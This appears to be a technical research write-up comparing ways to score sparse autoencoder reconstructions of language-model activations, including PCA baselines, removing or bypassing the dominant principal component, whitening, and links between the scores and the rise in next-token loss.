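According to *Rate-Distortion Theory of Gaussian Mixtures via Posterior Label Sampling* (2026), the corresponding bound is exact only if the average error per dimension is no larger than the smallest variance. Otherwise some components get no bits, and the bound is lower than the true minimum error. For example, with 1 bit in total for three components with variances 16, 4 and 1, the bound is 0.36 of the total variance, but the true minimum is 9/21 = 0.43.

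Real activations probably violate this condition at the error levels SAEs reach. In Quemy's measurements of Qwen2.5-7B's final layer, the smallest 2,861 directions hold at most 10% of the variance. The smallest variance can't be larger than the average across those directions, so the formula can be exact only when FVU is below about 0.125, and the true limit is likely much lower. Flatness helps explain the spectrum's effect, but a Gaussian baseline for an SAE would need the full water-filling calculation.

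### Sparse structure and the Gaussian limit

Activations aren't Gaussian, and for other data with the same variances, the Gaussian limit is closer to a worst case than a lower limit on error. *The Rate-Distortion Function and Excess-Distortion Exponent of Sparse Regression Codes* (2014) proves that a family of codes built from sparse sums of dictionary columns can match the Gaussian error for a very broad class of data with the same variance, but this requires an ideal encoder that would be far too slow in practice. Data with exploitable structure can be reconstructed with much less error than the Gaussian limit.

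For example, suppose each activation has four coordinates. One, chosen at random, is +10 or −10, and the other three are zero. Each coordinate has a variance of 100/4 = 25, so the spectrum is the flat (25, 25, 25, 25) from above. But 3 bits are enough for an exact reconstruction, two for the coordinate and one for the sign. The best Gaussian code with this spectrum has an FVU of 0.25 even with 4 bits. An SAE with eight dictionary directions and k = 1 would also have zero error, while keeping one principal component would leave an FVU of 0.75.

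*On the rate distortion function of Bernoulli Gaussian sequences* (Chang, 2009) studies a less extreme case, in which each number is Gaussian with a small probability p and zero otherwise. One way to code such data is to state which numbers are nonzero and then describe only those. Chang's bounds imply that this is close to optimal when p and the error are both small. With p at 0.01 and an FVU of 0.01, this method takes about 0.11 bits per number, compared with 3.3 for Gaussian data of the same variance.

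SAEs depend on structure of this kind. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) models an activation as a sum of a few features from a large set, each present in only a small fraction of the data. Some features may have several dimensions. If a feature's values lie on a circle, it has two equal variances, like a round Gaussian cloud, but a single angle locates any point on it. An SAE can keep reducing its error slightly by covering the circle with more directions, each active on a shorter arc. The circle and the cloud have the same covariance, so no measure of the spectrum can distinguish them.

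The opposite case is unstructured noise, which no dictionary can represent efficiently. Gao and colleagues suggest that noise could explain why their fits improve when they include a term for error that remains however large the dictionary becomes. In their formula for GPT-4, this remaining error is exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k), which is about 0.19 at k = 64 and 0.18 at k = 128. If two language models contain different amounts of noise, their FVUs will differ even at equal dictionary size, k and training. The gap could reflect a real difference in how decomposable the activations are, or it could come from meaningless variance.

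An SAE also has a different budget from the 4-bit codes, since it limits the number of active features rather than the number of bits in their coefficients. Under this limit, a flat spectrum without sparse structure is at an even greater disadvantage. Keeping one principal component at full precision leaves an FVU of 0.03 for the spectrum (97, 1, 1, 1) and 0.75 for (25, 25, 25, 25), a factor of 25, compared with 8 for the 4-bit codes.

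### Dividing SAE error by PCA error

Principal component analysis (PCA) provides a baseline that can be compared directly with an SAE's reconstruction error. Keeping the top k components gives the lowest squared error of any reconstruction confined to k fixed directions. The FVU of this reconstruction is the share of variance outside those components, so it depends only on the spectrum and not on any sparse structure.

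Delisle and Tan computed two such baselines outside PC1. Fixed PCA keeps the next 64 components for every token. Adaptive PCA keeps the 64 components with the largest squared values for each token. They fitted PCA on a million training activations and scored both baselines on 100,000 training activations, alongside one SAE per model with k = 64. The last two columns, which aren't in their paper, are the SAE's content FVU divided by each PCA baseline.

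| Model | Width | Fixed PCA | Adaptive PCA | SAE | SAE ÷ fixed | SAE ÷ adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 512 | 0.336 | 0.211 | 0.116 | 0.345 | 0.548 |
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 0.439 | 0.304 | 0.151 | 0.345 | 0.498 |
| GPT-2 | 768 | 0.545 | 0.362 | 0.141 | 0.260 | 0.391 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 0.660 | 0.528 | 0.229 | 0.347 | 0.434 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2,304 | 0.523 | 0.426 | 0.207 | 0.396 | 0.486 |
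| Qwen-2.5-7B | 3,584 | 0.595 | 0.472 | 0.316 | 0.531 | 0.669 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 3,584 | 0.522 | 0.435 | 0.210 | 0.403 | 0.483 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 4,096 | 0.745 | 0.639 | 0.282 | 0.378 | 0.441 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,096 | 0.693 | 0.585 | 0.247 | 0.356 | 0.421 |

The fixed-PCA error predicts much of how the nine models rank on the SAE's content error, with a rank correlation of 0.78. The pattern is clearest within Pythia, where the SAE's content error rises by a factor of 2.4 from 70M to 6.9B and the fixed-PCA error rises by a factor of 2.2. Their ratio stays between 0.345 and 0.378. Most of the apparent increase in difficulty with model size therefore coincides with a change in the spectrum.

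Width alone doesn't explain that change. A power law with an exponent of about 0.95 reproduces Pythia-70M's fixed-PCA error of 0.34. Extending the same law to Pythia-6.9B's width gives about 0.52, well below the measured 0.745. Matching the measured value takes an exponent of about 0.72. If the spectra are roughly power laws, variance in the larger model extends over more directions and decays more slowly. These exponents are only illustrative, because one measurement per model can't establish that the spectra follow power laws.

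Qwen-2.5-7B is an outlier, with a ratio of 0.531. Its spectrum outside PC1 is more concentrated than those of Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B, so its SAE should have an easier task than theirs, but Qwen has the highest content error. When Delisle and Tan removed PC1 before training, Qwen's ratio fell to 0.356, the same as Llama's with a standard SAE. Qwen's poor result is therefore probably due to its SAE having to reconstruct PC1, not to unusually difficult content.

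But the ratio's stability within Pythia depends on the choice of baseline. Dividing by the error of adaptive PCA instead gives 0.548 for Pythia-70M and 0.441 for Pythia-6.9B. By this measure, the SAE improves on PCA more in the larger model, while by the first measure it improves slightly less. Adaptive PCA is arguably the fairer baseline because, like an SAE, it chooses its directions for each token. But it also exploits some of the sparse structure whose benefit to the SAE the ratio is supposed to measure, so neither ratio is clearly the better one.

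Pairs of models with equal width provide another check, because k is then the same fraction of the width. Pythia-6.9B has higher fixed-PCA and SAE errors than Llama-3.1-8B. Qwen-2.5-7B also has higher errors than Gemma-2-9B on both measures, though the SAE gap nearly disappears (0.212 and 0.208) when PC1 is removed before training. GPT-2, however, has higher PCA errors than Pythia-160M on both baselines but a lower SAE error.

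Something other than the spectrum must therefore help GPT-2's SAE. GPT-2's activations may have more sparse structure, or the SAE may simply have trained better on them. We can't separate these explanations using the ratio, because it depends on both the structure of the data and how well one particular SAE found it.

### The same k at different widths

We can compare the budgets of the SAEs in the table in bits using the rough count from the research log, which adds the bits needed to identify the active features to 8 bits for each coefficient. If all combinations are equally likely, identifying 64 features takes about 407 bits with Pythia-70M's dictionary of 2,048 and about 600 with Pythia-6.9B's dictionary of 16,384. The coefficients add 512 bits in each case.

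The larger model's SAE gets 21% more bits for an activation with eight times as many dimensions. That is 1.8 bits per dimension for Pythia-70M and 0.27 for Pythia-6.9B. For flat Gaussian data, the lowest possible FVUs at these rates are 0.08 and 0.69. The real SAEs score 0.12 and 0.28, so real activations are far from flat Gaussian data, but the example shows how unequal the two rates are.

Setting k in proportion to width would give Pythia-6.9B 512 active features. These experiments didn't include such an SAE, but Delisle and Tan's separate GPT-2 runs provide a rough guide. In those runs, content FVU fell by 19% when k doubled from 32 to 64 and by 24% when it doubled again. If three doublings of k had similar effects in Pythia-6.9B, its content FVU would fall from 0.284 to somewhere between 0.12 and 0.15. That is close to Pythia-70M's 0.113, so most of the gap between the smallest and largest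 Pythia models could come from the fixed k.

A k proportional to model width is fairer than a fixed k only if wider models represent more about each token. If a token contains about the same number of features in every model, a fixed k is the right choice, because a proportional one gives wider models too many active latents. Gao and colleagues note that reconstruction becomes trivial as k approaches the width, so their scaling formula applies only when k is small. At the same k, Pythia-70M's SAE is much closer to that limit than Pythia-6.9B's.

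The research log estimated how many features each model needs, using SAEs trained for Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, which is twice as wide. The estimate was the smallest k at which using the reconstructions raised the model's loss by no more than 10%. In the middle layers, this was 117 features for the smaller model and 188 for the larger. Across two depths and two loss targets, the larger model needed 1.36 to 1.72 times as many features, so the required k increased, but by less than the width did.

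Those SAEs had trained on only 10 million tokens each. With 100 million tokens and k = 32, the loss rose by 10.2% for Pythia-70M and 8.0% for Pythia-410M. Pythia-410M therefore met the 10% target and Pythia-70M nearly did, both with far fewer features than estimated. The original estimates mostly reflected undertraining, so we can't use them to determine whether k should grow with width.

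## Ways to correct a comparison and what each one costs

Researchers can correct for these differences by weighting an existing autoencoder's errors differently when they compute the score, or by changing the activations the autoencoder learns from. The second method produces a different autoencoder. Papers use words like "normalized" and "whitened" for both methods, so readers need to check which one a paper used.

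Most corrected scores have the same form as FVU. A rule M rescales the error and the deviation from the mean in the same way before squaring:

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|M(x-\hat{x})\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|M(x-\mu)\|^2}$$

The table applies several rules to toy models A and B from the first section, assuming that B's deviations from its mean are (±1, ±1).

| Score | What M does | Toy A | Toy B |
|---|---|---|---|
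| FVU | Nothing | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Unit length | Divides by the token's distance from the mean | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Large tokens dropped | Multiplies by 1 for kept tokens and 0 for dropped ones | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Content FVU | Removes the component along PC1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Whitened FVU | Divides each principal component by its standard deviation | 0.14 | 0.25 |

The unit-length and token-dropping rules correct for unusual tokens. They change nothing here because all four activations in each toy model are equally far from the mean. The last two rules correct for unusual directions.

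### Subtracting the mean

FVU already subtracts μ, so adding a fixed vector to every raw activation doesn't affect it. The spectrum doesn't change either, even when PC1 and the mean point in almost the same direction. In the middle layer of Pythia-1.4B, Delisle and Tan measured an absolute cosine of 0.95 between the two, yet PC1 holds 96% of the variance around the mean. The same few spike tokens probably explain both the alignment and the large share of variance. They pull the mean a short way along PC1, but subtracting the mean doesn't change the distance between the spikes and the ordinary tokens.

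Subtracting a mean taken from other text or other tokens can also mislead, and this becomes a practical problem once researchers start dropping tokens.

### One experiment on four models

Delisle and Tan trained SAEs on activations preprocessed in different ways, with three random starts per method. They undid the preprocessing before scoring, so the scores below are in the original units. Each cell gives total FVU, then content FVU.

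| Training method | GPT-2 | Pythia-1.4B | Qwen-2.5-7B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.0043 / 0.137 | 0.0091 / 0.221 | 0.00040 / 0.323 | 0.044 / 0.198 |
| Coordinate normalization | 0.0044 / 0.138 | 0.0091 / 0.222 | 0.00059 / 0.474 | 0.043 / 0.195 |
| Large tokens left out | 3.5 / 77 | 0.080 / 1.85 | 0.32 / 253 | 6.4 / 24 |
| Bypass | 0.0043 / 0.134 | 0.0090 / 0.219 | 0.00025 / 0.202 | 0.043 / 0.195 |
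| Whitening | 0.0049 / 0.134 | 0.0095 / 0.218 | 0.00096 / 0.196 | 0.049 / 0.200 |

The bypass SAEs use 63 features plus one stored number per token, and the others use 64 features. Coordinate normalization stores two further numbers per token to restore the original scale. The evaluation covers only 64 short text sequences, so differences of a percent or two are weak evidence.

### Scaling tokens to unit length

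The per-token FVU described earlier divides each centred activation and its error by the activation's length, so a spike counts no more than any other token. This nearly removes PC1's dominance. For a public GPT-2 SAE from Gao and colleagues, Delisle and Tan found that content FVU was 10.9 times total FVU in the original units but 1.03 times total FVU after normalization.

The score still depends on how the ordinary tokens' variance is spread over directions. It can also understate errors that become large when the original length is restored. Suppose ordinary deviations have length 1 and a spike has length 100. If the spike is scaled to length 1 and reconstructed with a squared error of 0.0001, restoring its length multiplies that error by 10,000. The error is then 1, which equals an ordinary token's entire squared deviation.

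Training an SAE on scaled activations penalizes such errors only weakly. This may be why coordinate normalization, which subtracts each activation's mean coordinate before scaling it, raised Qwen's content FVU from 0.323 to 0.474. In the other three models it changed content FVU by less than 2%. Combining corrections can also give a worse result than using one alone. In GPT-2, coordinate normalization with bypass gave a content FVU of 0.147, higher than with either method by itself.

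### Dropping large tokens

A score that skips tokens above a length cutoff is insensitive to the frequency and size of spikes, but it still depends on the spectrum of the ordinary tokens. The earlier results for Qwen Scope showed how much the cutoff matters, and the choice of mean matters too.

Spikes pull the mean towards themselves, so every ordinary token lies slightly to one side of it. If an evaluator drops the spikes but keeps the old mean, this shared displacement counts as variance along PC1. Let p be the fraction of tokens that are spikes, all of length S along PC1. The ordinary tokens are then a distance pS from the mean, and after dropping the spikes

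$$\frac{\text{apparent variance along PC1}}{\text{variance elsewhere}} \approx \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{w_1}{1-w_1}$$

In Qwen, large tokens make up 1.9% of the text and w1 is 99.888%, so the formula predicts that PC1 will still account for about 94% of the apparent variance after those tokens are removed. Delisle and Tan's scores on the remaining tokens imply 95%. For GPT-2, the formula predicts 30% and the scores imply 31%. The displacement would explain why Qwen's standard SAE has a total FVU of 0.014 but a content FVU of 0.278 on the remaining tokens. Recomputing the mean on the remaining tokens removes the displacement.

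Dropping large tokens from the training data is riskier. The GPT-2 SAE trained this way had a total FVU of 3.5 on all tokens, meaning its error was 3.5 times that of always predicting the mean. Using its reconstructions raised GPT-2's next-token loss to 5.32, compared with 4.11 for the standard SAE. But on the kept tokens, its content FVU was 0.134, slightly better than the standard SAE's 0.136. An evaluator who also dropped large tokens from the test data would see a small improvement and miss the failure.

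Qwen's SAE didn't get even that benefit. On the kept tokens, its content FVU rose from 0.278 to 0.343.

### Scoring outside PC1 and training without it

Let v be the unit vector along PC1. The matrix P = vvᵀ keeps only the PC1 component of a vector, and Q = I − P removes it. Content FVU then has Q in the place of M:

$$\mathrm{FVU}_{\mathrm{content}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|Q(x-\hat{x})\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|Q(x-\mu)\|^2}$$

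If the reconstructions stay fixed, rescaling the activations' variation along PC1 does not change this score. The score still depends on the rest of the spectrum and on errors that spike tokens cause outside PC1.

Delisle and Tan's training correction, bypass, removes PC1 from the SAE's input and adds the original component back to its output:

$$\hat{x} = \mu + b + W_{dec}\,z\big(Q(x-\mu)\big) + P(x-\mu)$$

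Here z contains the SAE's 64 active coefficients, computed from the activation without PC1. The SAE therefore no longer has to use features to rebuild PC1, but the language model still receives the PC1 signal it needs.

Bypass stores the PC1 value, so it uses one more number per token than a standard SAE. To check whether this explained the improvement, Delisle and Tan reduced bypass's k to 63, which made the counts equal. With this setting, bypass kept 68–80% of its reduction in content error in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Gemma-2-2B. It kept 99.4% in Qwen, so the extra number explains almost none of the gain there. Qwen's content error and total error both still fell by 38%.

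Two-thirds of Qwen's improvement comes from large tokens, where mean squared error outside PC1 fell from 21,004 to 2,506. In GPT-2, 84% of the much smaller improvement comes from ordinary tokens. Bypass also makes the most important features more reproducible. Delisle and Tan ranked Qwen's features by how much removing each one raised the model's loss. Without bypass, only 6% of the top 50 had a close match in an SAE trained from another random start, compared with 99.5% with bypass.

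Bypass doesn't make total FVU comparable across models, though. It makes the SAE's PC1 error nearly zero by construction, so total FVU is almost exactly content FVU times 1 − w1. Across the nine models, total FVU under bypass still varies 271-fold, while content FVU varies 2.5-fold.

Bypass also counts the copied part of the activation as explained. Any report of Qwen's 99.98% of variance explained under bypass should add that 99.89% comes from one copied number. An autoencoder that copied every component would get a perfect score without explaining anything. An NLA would have the same problem, since a bypass there would have to send a number alongside the text.

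### Whitening

Bypass treats one direction specially, while whitening rescales all of them. It rotates the activation onto its principal components and divides each one by its standard deviation, so that every component has a variance of 1. Scoring in these units gives

$$\mathrm{FVU}_{\mathrm{white}} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_i \frac{\varepsilon_i}{\lambda_i}$$

This score is the unweighted average of the fraction of variance left unexplained along each principal component. Each component counts equally regardless of its variance, so neither PC1 nor the next few components can dominate the score.

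The drawback of whitening is that it gives a direction containing only noise as much weight as any other. Suppose a model has 10 signal directions with a variance of 10 each and 90 noise directions with a variance of 0.01 each. An autoencoder that reconstructs all the signal and none of the noise has an ordinary FVU of 0.009 and a whitened FVU of 0.90. Another that reconstructs 50 noise directions and nothing else has an ordinary FVU of 0.995 but a whitened FVU of 0.50, so it looks better than the first after whitening. A low-variance direction isn't necessarily noise, but whitening gives it full weight whether it is or not.

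Whitening also depends on accurate estimates of the small variances. Sarawatula and Klindt (2025), in *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, estimated the covariance of Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions from 32,768 activations. Even if the true variances were all equal and the samples independent, Gaussian data of that size would give estimates ranging from about 0.54 to 1.60 times the true value.

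They trained pairs of SAEs, one with whitening and one without, on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. Some pairs used a fixed k, and others used the older ReLU design, which penalizes large coefficients instead of fixing how many are nonzero. Each SAE was trained on 500 million tokens and had a dictionary of 16,384 or 65,536 features. The table shows averages over all settings. Probing accuracy is the accuracy of a classifier that uses a single SAE feature, and the loss score is a version of loss recovered.

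| Measure | ReLU | ReLU, whitened | TopK | TopK, whitened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.813 | 0.772 | 0.837 | 0.794 |
| Loss score | 0.980 | 0.954 | 0.990 | 0.968 |
| Probing accuracy | 0.757 | 0.812 | 0.754 | 0.809 |

Variance explained falls by about 5%, which the researchers call modest, but the unexplained fraction rises by 22% for ReLU SAEs and 26% for TopK. The shortfall in the loss score more than doubles for ReLU and triples for TopK.

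However, probing accuracy rises by more than five percentage points in both designs. ReLU SAEs also improve on two tests of how cleanly their features separate concepts, while TopK SAEs show no significant change on either. Removing PC1 alone doesn't seem to produce the probing gain. In Delisle and Tan's single-feature tests on the same two models, bypassing PC1 slightly lowered accuracy, from 55.6% to 55.5% for Pythia-160M and from 59.2% to 58.5% for Gemma-2-2B. The tasks and layers differed, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

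Sarawatula and Klindt suggest that whitening worsens reconstruction because the SAE uses some of its capacity on noisy directions. But they undo the whitening before computing the reconstruction loss, so the loss still weights directions by their variance. A TopK SAE could in principle cancel the whitening by adjusting its weights. Their explanation can still hold indirectly. For instance, if the training code fixes the length of each dictionary direction, TopK selects features by their size in whitened units.

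Delisle and Tan used a gentler version that divides component i by √(λᵢ + ε) instead of √λᵢ. The constant ε limits how much small components grow. The corresponding score is

$$\frac{\sum_i \varepsilon_i/(\lambda_i+\epsilon)}{\sum_i \lambda_i/(\lambda_i+\epsilon)}$$

where εᵢ is still the error along direction i and ϵ (the regularization constant) has no index. With ϵ at zero this is the whitened score, and as ϵ grows it approaches ordinary FVU.

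ϵ is set to 0.0001 times PC1's variance, which has very different effects in different models. In Qwen, the variance outside PC1 totals only about 11 times ϵ, so at most 11 of the other 3,583 directions can have a variance above ϵ. Most of the rest are scaled by nearly the same factor, so the method shrinks PC1 and leaves much of the remaining spectrum as it was, which is close to what bypass does.

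This would explain why whitening and bypass cut Qwen's content error by similar amounts, 39% and 38%. But whitening also multiplied total error by 2.4, because the SAE reconstructed PC1 less precisely. In Gemma-2-2B, the variance outside PC1 is roughly 2,900 times ϵ, so whitening does flatten the spectrum, and content error rose by about 1%. Qwen's result is therefore weak evidence for full whitening.

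### When the dominant direction matters

A reconstruction can have a low content FVU and still severely degrade the language model's predictions. If we replace the PC1 component of every reconstruction from Qwen's standard SAE with its average, content FVU stays at 0.33. But as noted earlier, making the same replacement in the original activations more than tripled Qwen's next-token loss. Replacing the component along a random direction raised the loss by less than 0.01.

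Sun and colleagues' study of dense features supports the same objection. When they removed the directions of the dense features and trained a new SAE, most of the dense features didn't form again. When they instead removed the directions of an equal number of ordinary features, many dense features still formed. The dense signal therefore belongs to the residual stream, and a score that excludes it ignores part of what an autoencoder is supposed to reconstruct. The experiment doesn't establish how much the language model relies on that signal.

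PC1 sometimes carries information. In Llama-3.1-8B, Delisle and Tan used linear regression to predict the model's next-token surprisal. PC1 alone accounted for 32% of the variation, and all the other directions together accounted for 19%. This is probably because Llama's PC1 marks the first token, and the token after it is hard to predict. A reconstruction that lost PC1 would lose this information, simple as it is.

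The best approach is to report both scores, along with w1 and the unexplained fraction along PC1. Readers can then see a failure on PC1, and a good reconstruction of PC1 can't hide errors elsewhere. The PC1 fraction should be reported directly because calculating it from rounded values of the other three quantities can be very inaccurate when w1 is near 1.

Anyone who needs a single number could remove PC1 from the denominator only:

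$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x-\hat{x}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|Q(x-\mu)\|^2} = \frac{\mathrm{FVU}}{1-w_1}$$

This correction uses the shortcut for content FVU, from the section on PC1, as the score itself. It divides the autoencoder's error by the error of a baseline that reconstructs PC1 perfectly and outputs the mean along every other direction. The numerator still includes errors along PC1, so an autoencoder that destroyed PC1 in Qwen would score above 800.

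But the score can also exaggerate trivial errors. Qwen's whitened SAE leaves only 0.07% of the variance along PC1 unexplained, yet this raises its score to 0.78, compared with 0.20 for the bypass SAE. Qwen's next-token loss is 2.465 with either SAE's reconstructions, so the large penalty for the whitened SAE appears unwarranted here.

### Choosing how many components to remove

Nothing in the mathematics requires stopping at PC1. Removing the top r components gives

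$$\mathrm{FVU}_{>r} = \frac{\sum_{i>r}\varepsilon_i}{\sum_{i>r}\lambda_i}$$

and the choice of r can decide which model wins. Suppose model C has variances of (80, 10, 5, 5) and errors of (0, 4, 1, 1), and model D has variances of (40, 20, 20, 20) and errors of (0, 2, 5, 5).

| Components removed | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.25 |

C scores better with nothing removed, D scores better with PC1 removed, and C scores better again with the top two PCs removed. An analyst who tried all three but reported only one could make either model look better.

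Some evidence supports removing only one component. Delisle and Tan removed up to 50 components from Pythia-160M's activations before training SAEs. The share of top-50 features that recurred in another training run rose from 4% to 86% after they removed one component, then stayed between 74% and 90% as they removed more. The experiment used one model and two random starts, and it measured whether features recur, so it doesn't establish the best r for a reconstruction score.

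The second component (PC2) also matters more in some models than in others. Replacing it with its average raised GPT-2's loss by 0.29, over a third of the increase from replacing PC1, but had almost no effect in Qwen. In Pythia-160M, PC2 accounts for about 9% of the variance outside PC1 at layer 6 and 15% at layer 10. A rule such as "remove every component with more than 10% of the remaining variance" would therefore remove PC2 at layer 10 but not at layer 6.

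Fixing r before looking at the scores prevents researchers from picking the value that gives the result they want. Plotting the score against r is better, because readers can see whether the ranking depends on r. The same precautions apply to ϵ, the length cutoff for tokens and the length of the texts.

### Reporting error direction by direction

Instead of choosing weights, researchers can publish the unexplained fraction εᵢ/λᵢ for each principal component, along with its variance λᵢ. Readers can then calculate total FVU, content FVU, whitened FVU or the score for any r. They can't calculate the unit-length or token-dropping scores, which depend on how errors vary between tokens.

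Splitting the error into just two parts reveals differences that a single score would hide. Delisle and Tan's total and content scores are precise enough to estimate the unexplained fraction along PC1 for two of the training methods.

| Model | Whitened: along PC1 | Whitened: elsewhere | Large tokens left out: along PC1 | Large tokens left out: elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.07% | 13% | 112% | 7,700% |
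| Pythia-1.4B | 0.06% | 22% | 0.4% | 185% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.07% | 20% | 0.4% | 25,300% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.6% | 20% | 133% | 2,400% |

SAEs trained without large tokens fail in every model, but in different ways. In GPT-2 and Gemma, they lose PC1 completely and add large errors in other directions. In Pythia-1.4B and Qwen, they reconstruct PC1 well, and nearly all the error is in other directions.

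A full list of directions is harder to compare across models. The tenth components of GPT-2 and Qwen share a rank, but there is no reason to think they have similar functions. Wider models also have more components, so a plot by rank covers a different range for each width. Grouping components into bands that each hold, say, a tenth of the variance outside PC1 makes the plots easier to align, though it doesn't make the bands equivalent in meaning. The fractions for the smallest components are also unreliable, because a small error in estimating λᵢ changes the ratio a lot.

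### Crediting only what a simpler method misses

Replacing the mean in FVU's denominator with a stronger competitor g gives a stricter test:

$$\mathrm{skill} = 1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x-\hat{x}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x-g\|^2}$$

The PCA baselines in the previous section follow this idea. Another option is to predict the activation from an earlier layer of the same model, since much of the residual stream changes little from layer to layer.

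Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *ReSAE*, build this prediction into training. They choose several layers and fit a linear map plus a constant from each chosen layer to the next. The SAE at the later layer learns only the part that the map fails to predict:

$$r = x_{\mathrm{later}} - (A\,x_{\mathrm{earlier}} + c)$$

The method rebuilds the full activation by applying the linear map to the reconstruction of the earlier layer and adding the SAE's reconstruction of r, the part the map doesn't predict. The tests covered layers 0, 6, 12 and 18 of Pythia-1.4B, with k from 40 to 320. Standard SAEs explained 82–90% of the variance in the original activations, and the new SAEs explained 78–86%. The new SAEs explained 70–83% of the variance in r alone. This last range is lower because it excludes the variance that the linear map could predict.

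Despite their lower scores, the new SAEs gave the language model a lower loss than the standard SAEs at every k when the researchers replaced all four layers using reconstructions of clean activations. Their best loss was 2.398, compared with 2.260 for the intact model. When each replacement affected the input to the next SAE, the standard SAEs did better at very low k and the new ones did better at k = 160 and 320. In Gemma-2-9B, the new SAEs roughly halved the rise in loss under this harder test. But they usually did worse at removing a misleading attribute from Pythia's activations without damaging the information a task needs.

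The variance figures come from reconstructions with unequal feature budgets. At layer 18, the new method's reconstruction uses the active features of all four SAEs, while the standard reconstruction uses only the features at that layer. The loss comparison is fairer because it replaces all four layers together, which makes the budgets equal.

In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) fit a linear map from the activation x to the SAE's error, add the predicted error to the reconstruction, and measure the variance that remains unexplained. In the middle layers of two Gemma 2 models, this unexplained variance was roughly constant across dictionary sizes when L0 was fixed. Larger dictionaries mainly reduced the linearly predictable part of the error.

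The remainder, meaning the part of an SAE's error that a linear map of the activation x can't predict, helps identify the kind of error the SAE makes, but it would be a bad score for ranking autoencoders. If an autoencoder always outputs zero, its error is x, which a linear map can predict perfectly, so the remainder is zero, the best possible value. A prediction from an earlier layer doesn't have this flaw, because its input doesn't include the activation it is supposed to predict.

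An earlier-layer baseline is hard to use for comparing language models because the result depends on which earlier layer is chosen. Poduval and colleagues found that linear maps predicted less of Gemma-2-9B's variance as the gap between layers grew. Spikes make the choice more important. In Pythia-1.4B, Delisle and Tan traced much of PC1 to the feed-forward block in layer 3. A linear map from layer 0 to layer 6 probably predicts the spikes poorly because that nonlinear block lies between them, but a map from layer 6 to layer 12 can carry forward the spikes already present at layer 6. PC1 could therefore dominate r at layer 6 and nearly vanish from it at layer 12. If two language models have different numbers of layers and their spikes begin at different depths, there is no obvious way to choose matching baselines.

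## Whether corrected scores track damage to the model's predictions

The corrected scores can rank the same models in different orders, and the activations alone don't show which order is right. One external check is how much a model's next-token loss rises when reconstructions replace its activations. The formula for this increase doesn't include the variance, so a dominant direction can't shrink it by enlarging a denominator. But an error of a given size raises loss more in some models than in others, and many papers divide the increase by a denominator of their own.

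### Denominators for the loss

Let C be the intact model's loss and C_SAE its loss with the reconstructions in place. Splice cost is C_SAE − C, in nats per predicted token (the unit of loss under natural logarithms). A cost of 0.1 nats means that the model gives the correct next token about 10% less probability, taking a geometric average. If C₀ is the loss with the activation set to zero, then

$$\text{loss recovered} = 1 - \frac{C_{SAE} - C}{C_0 - C}$$

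*Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) uses this definition, Karvonen and colleagues use an equivalent one in SAEBench, and *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) still applies it to the residual stream.

Loss recovered is measured relative to how much the loss rises when the activation is zeroed, and that rise differs between language models. Suppose reconstructions raise the loss by 0.1 nats in two models, while zeroing the activation raises it by 4 nats in one and 10 in the other. Loss recovered is then 97.5% in the first model and 99% in the second, although the damage is the same.

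PC1 may account for much of that difference, since zeroing an activation removes PC1 along with everything else. In Delisle and Tan's test, replacing PC1 with its average raised the loss by 5.87 nats in Qwen-2.5-7B but only 0.33 in Gemma-2-9B. If those damaged losses counted as 0% and the intact losses as 100%, Qwen's SAE would score 98% and Gemma's 76%, even though splicing in Gemma's SAE raises the loss less. That scale is only an illustration, but it shows how an easily reconstructed PC1 could raise loss recovered, much as it lowers total FVU. Replacing activations with their mean instead of zero, as the SharedSAE researchers did, doesn't solve this, because the mean also lacks each token's PC1 value.

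Even the undivided increase in loss is a flawed measure, because it can be negative. Replacing the second principal component with its average lowered Gemma-2-9B's loss from 2.759 to 2.665, so an SAE that missed this component could score better than one that reconstructed it. Gao and colleagues also measure the KL divergence between the model's predictions with and without the reconstructions. KL divergence compares the whole distribution over next tokens and is never negative, so any change in the predictions counts as error, even one that lowers the loss.

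### Sensitivity and variance

A short expansion explains why a reconstruction can score well on variance and still do a lot of damage. With e = x − x̂ as before, and g the gradient of the loss L with respect to the activation,

$$L(\hat{x}) - L(x) \approx -\,g\cdot e$$

*Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* uses this approximation to argue that the loss depends on how sensitive the model is along each direction, while reconstruction scores depend on how the activations vary.

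The first-order term can have either sign, and it averages to zero if the errors are unrelated to the gradient. The next term in the expansion then matters most. If the errors along different principal components are also uncorrelated with each other and unrelated to the curvature, the average cost is roughly

$$\text{splice cost} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i h_i\,\varepsilon_i$$

where εᵢ is the mean squared error along component i and hᵢ is the average curvature of the loss along it. FVU, content FVU and whitened FVU also weight the εᵢ, but none of their weights comes from hᵢ.

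Suppose two autoencoders reconstruct the activations of toy model A, which have variances of 9 and 1 along their two axes. The first autoencoder has mean squared errors of 0.4 and 0.1 along those axes, and the second has 0.1 and 0.4. Both have an FVU of 0.05, but their content FVUs, which exclude PC1, are 0.1 and 0.4. If the loss has curvatures of 0.02 and 0.4 along the axes, splicing in the reconstructions raises it by 0.024 for the first autoencoder and 0.081 for the second, so the one with the lower content FVU does less damage. If the curvatures are swapped, the loss increases swap too, and the autoencoder with the lower content FVU does more damage. Removing PC1 from the score therefore helps predict damage only when the loss is less sensitive to errors along PC1 than to errors in other directions.

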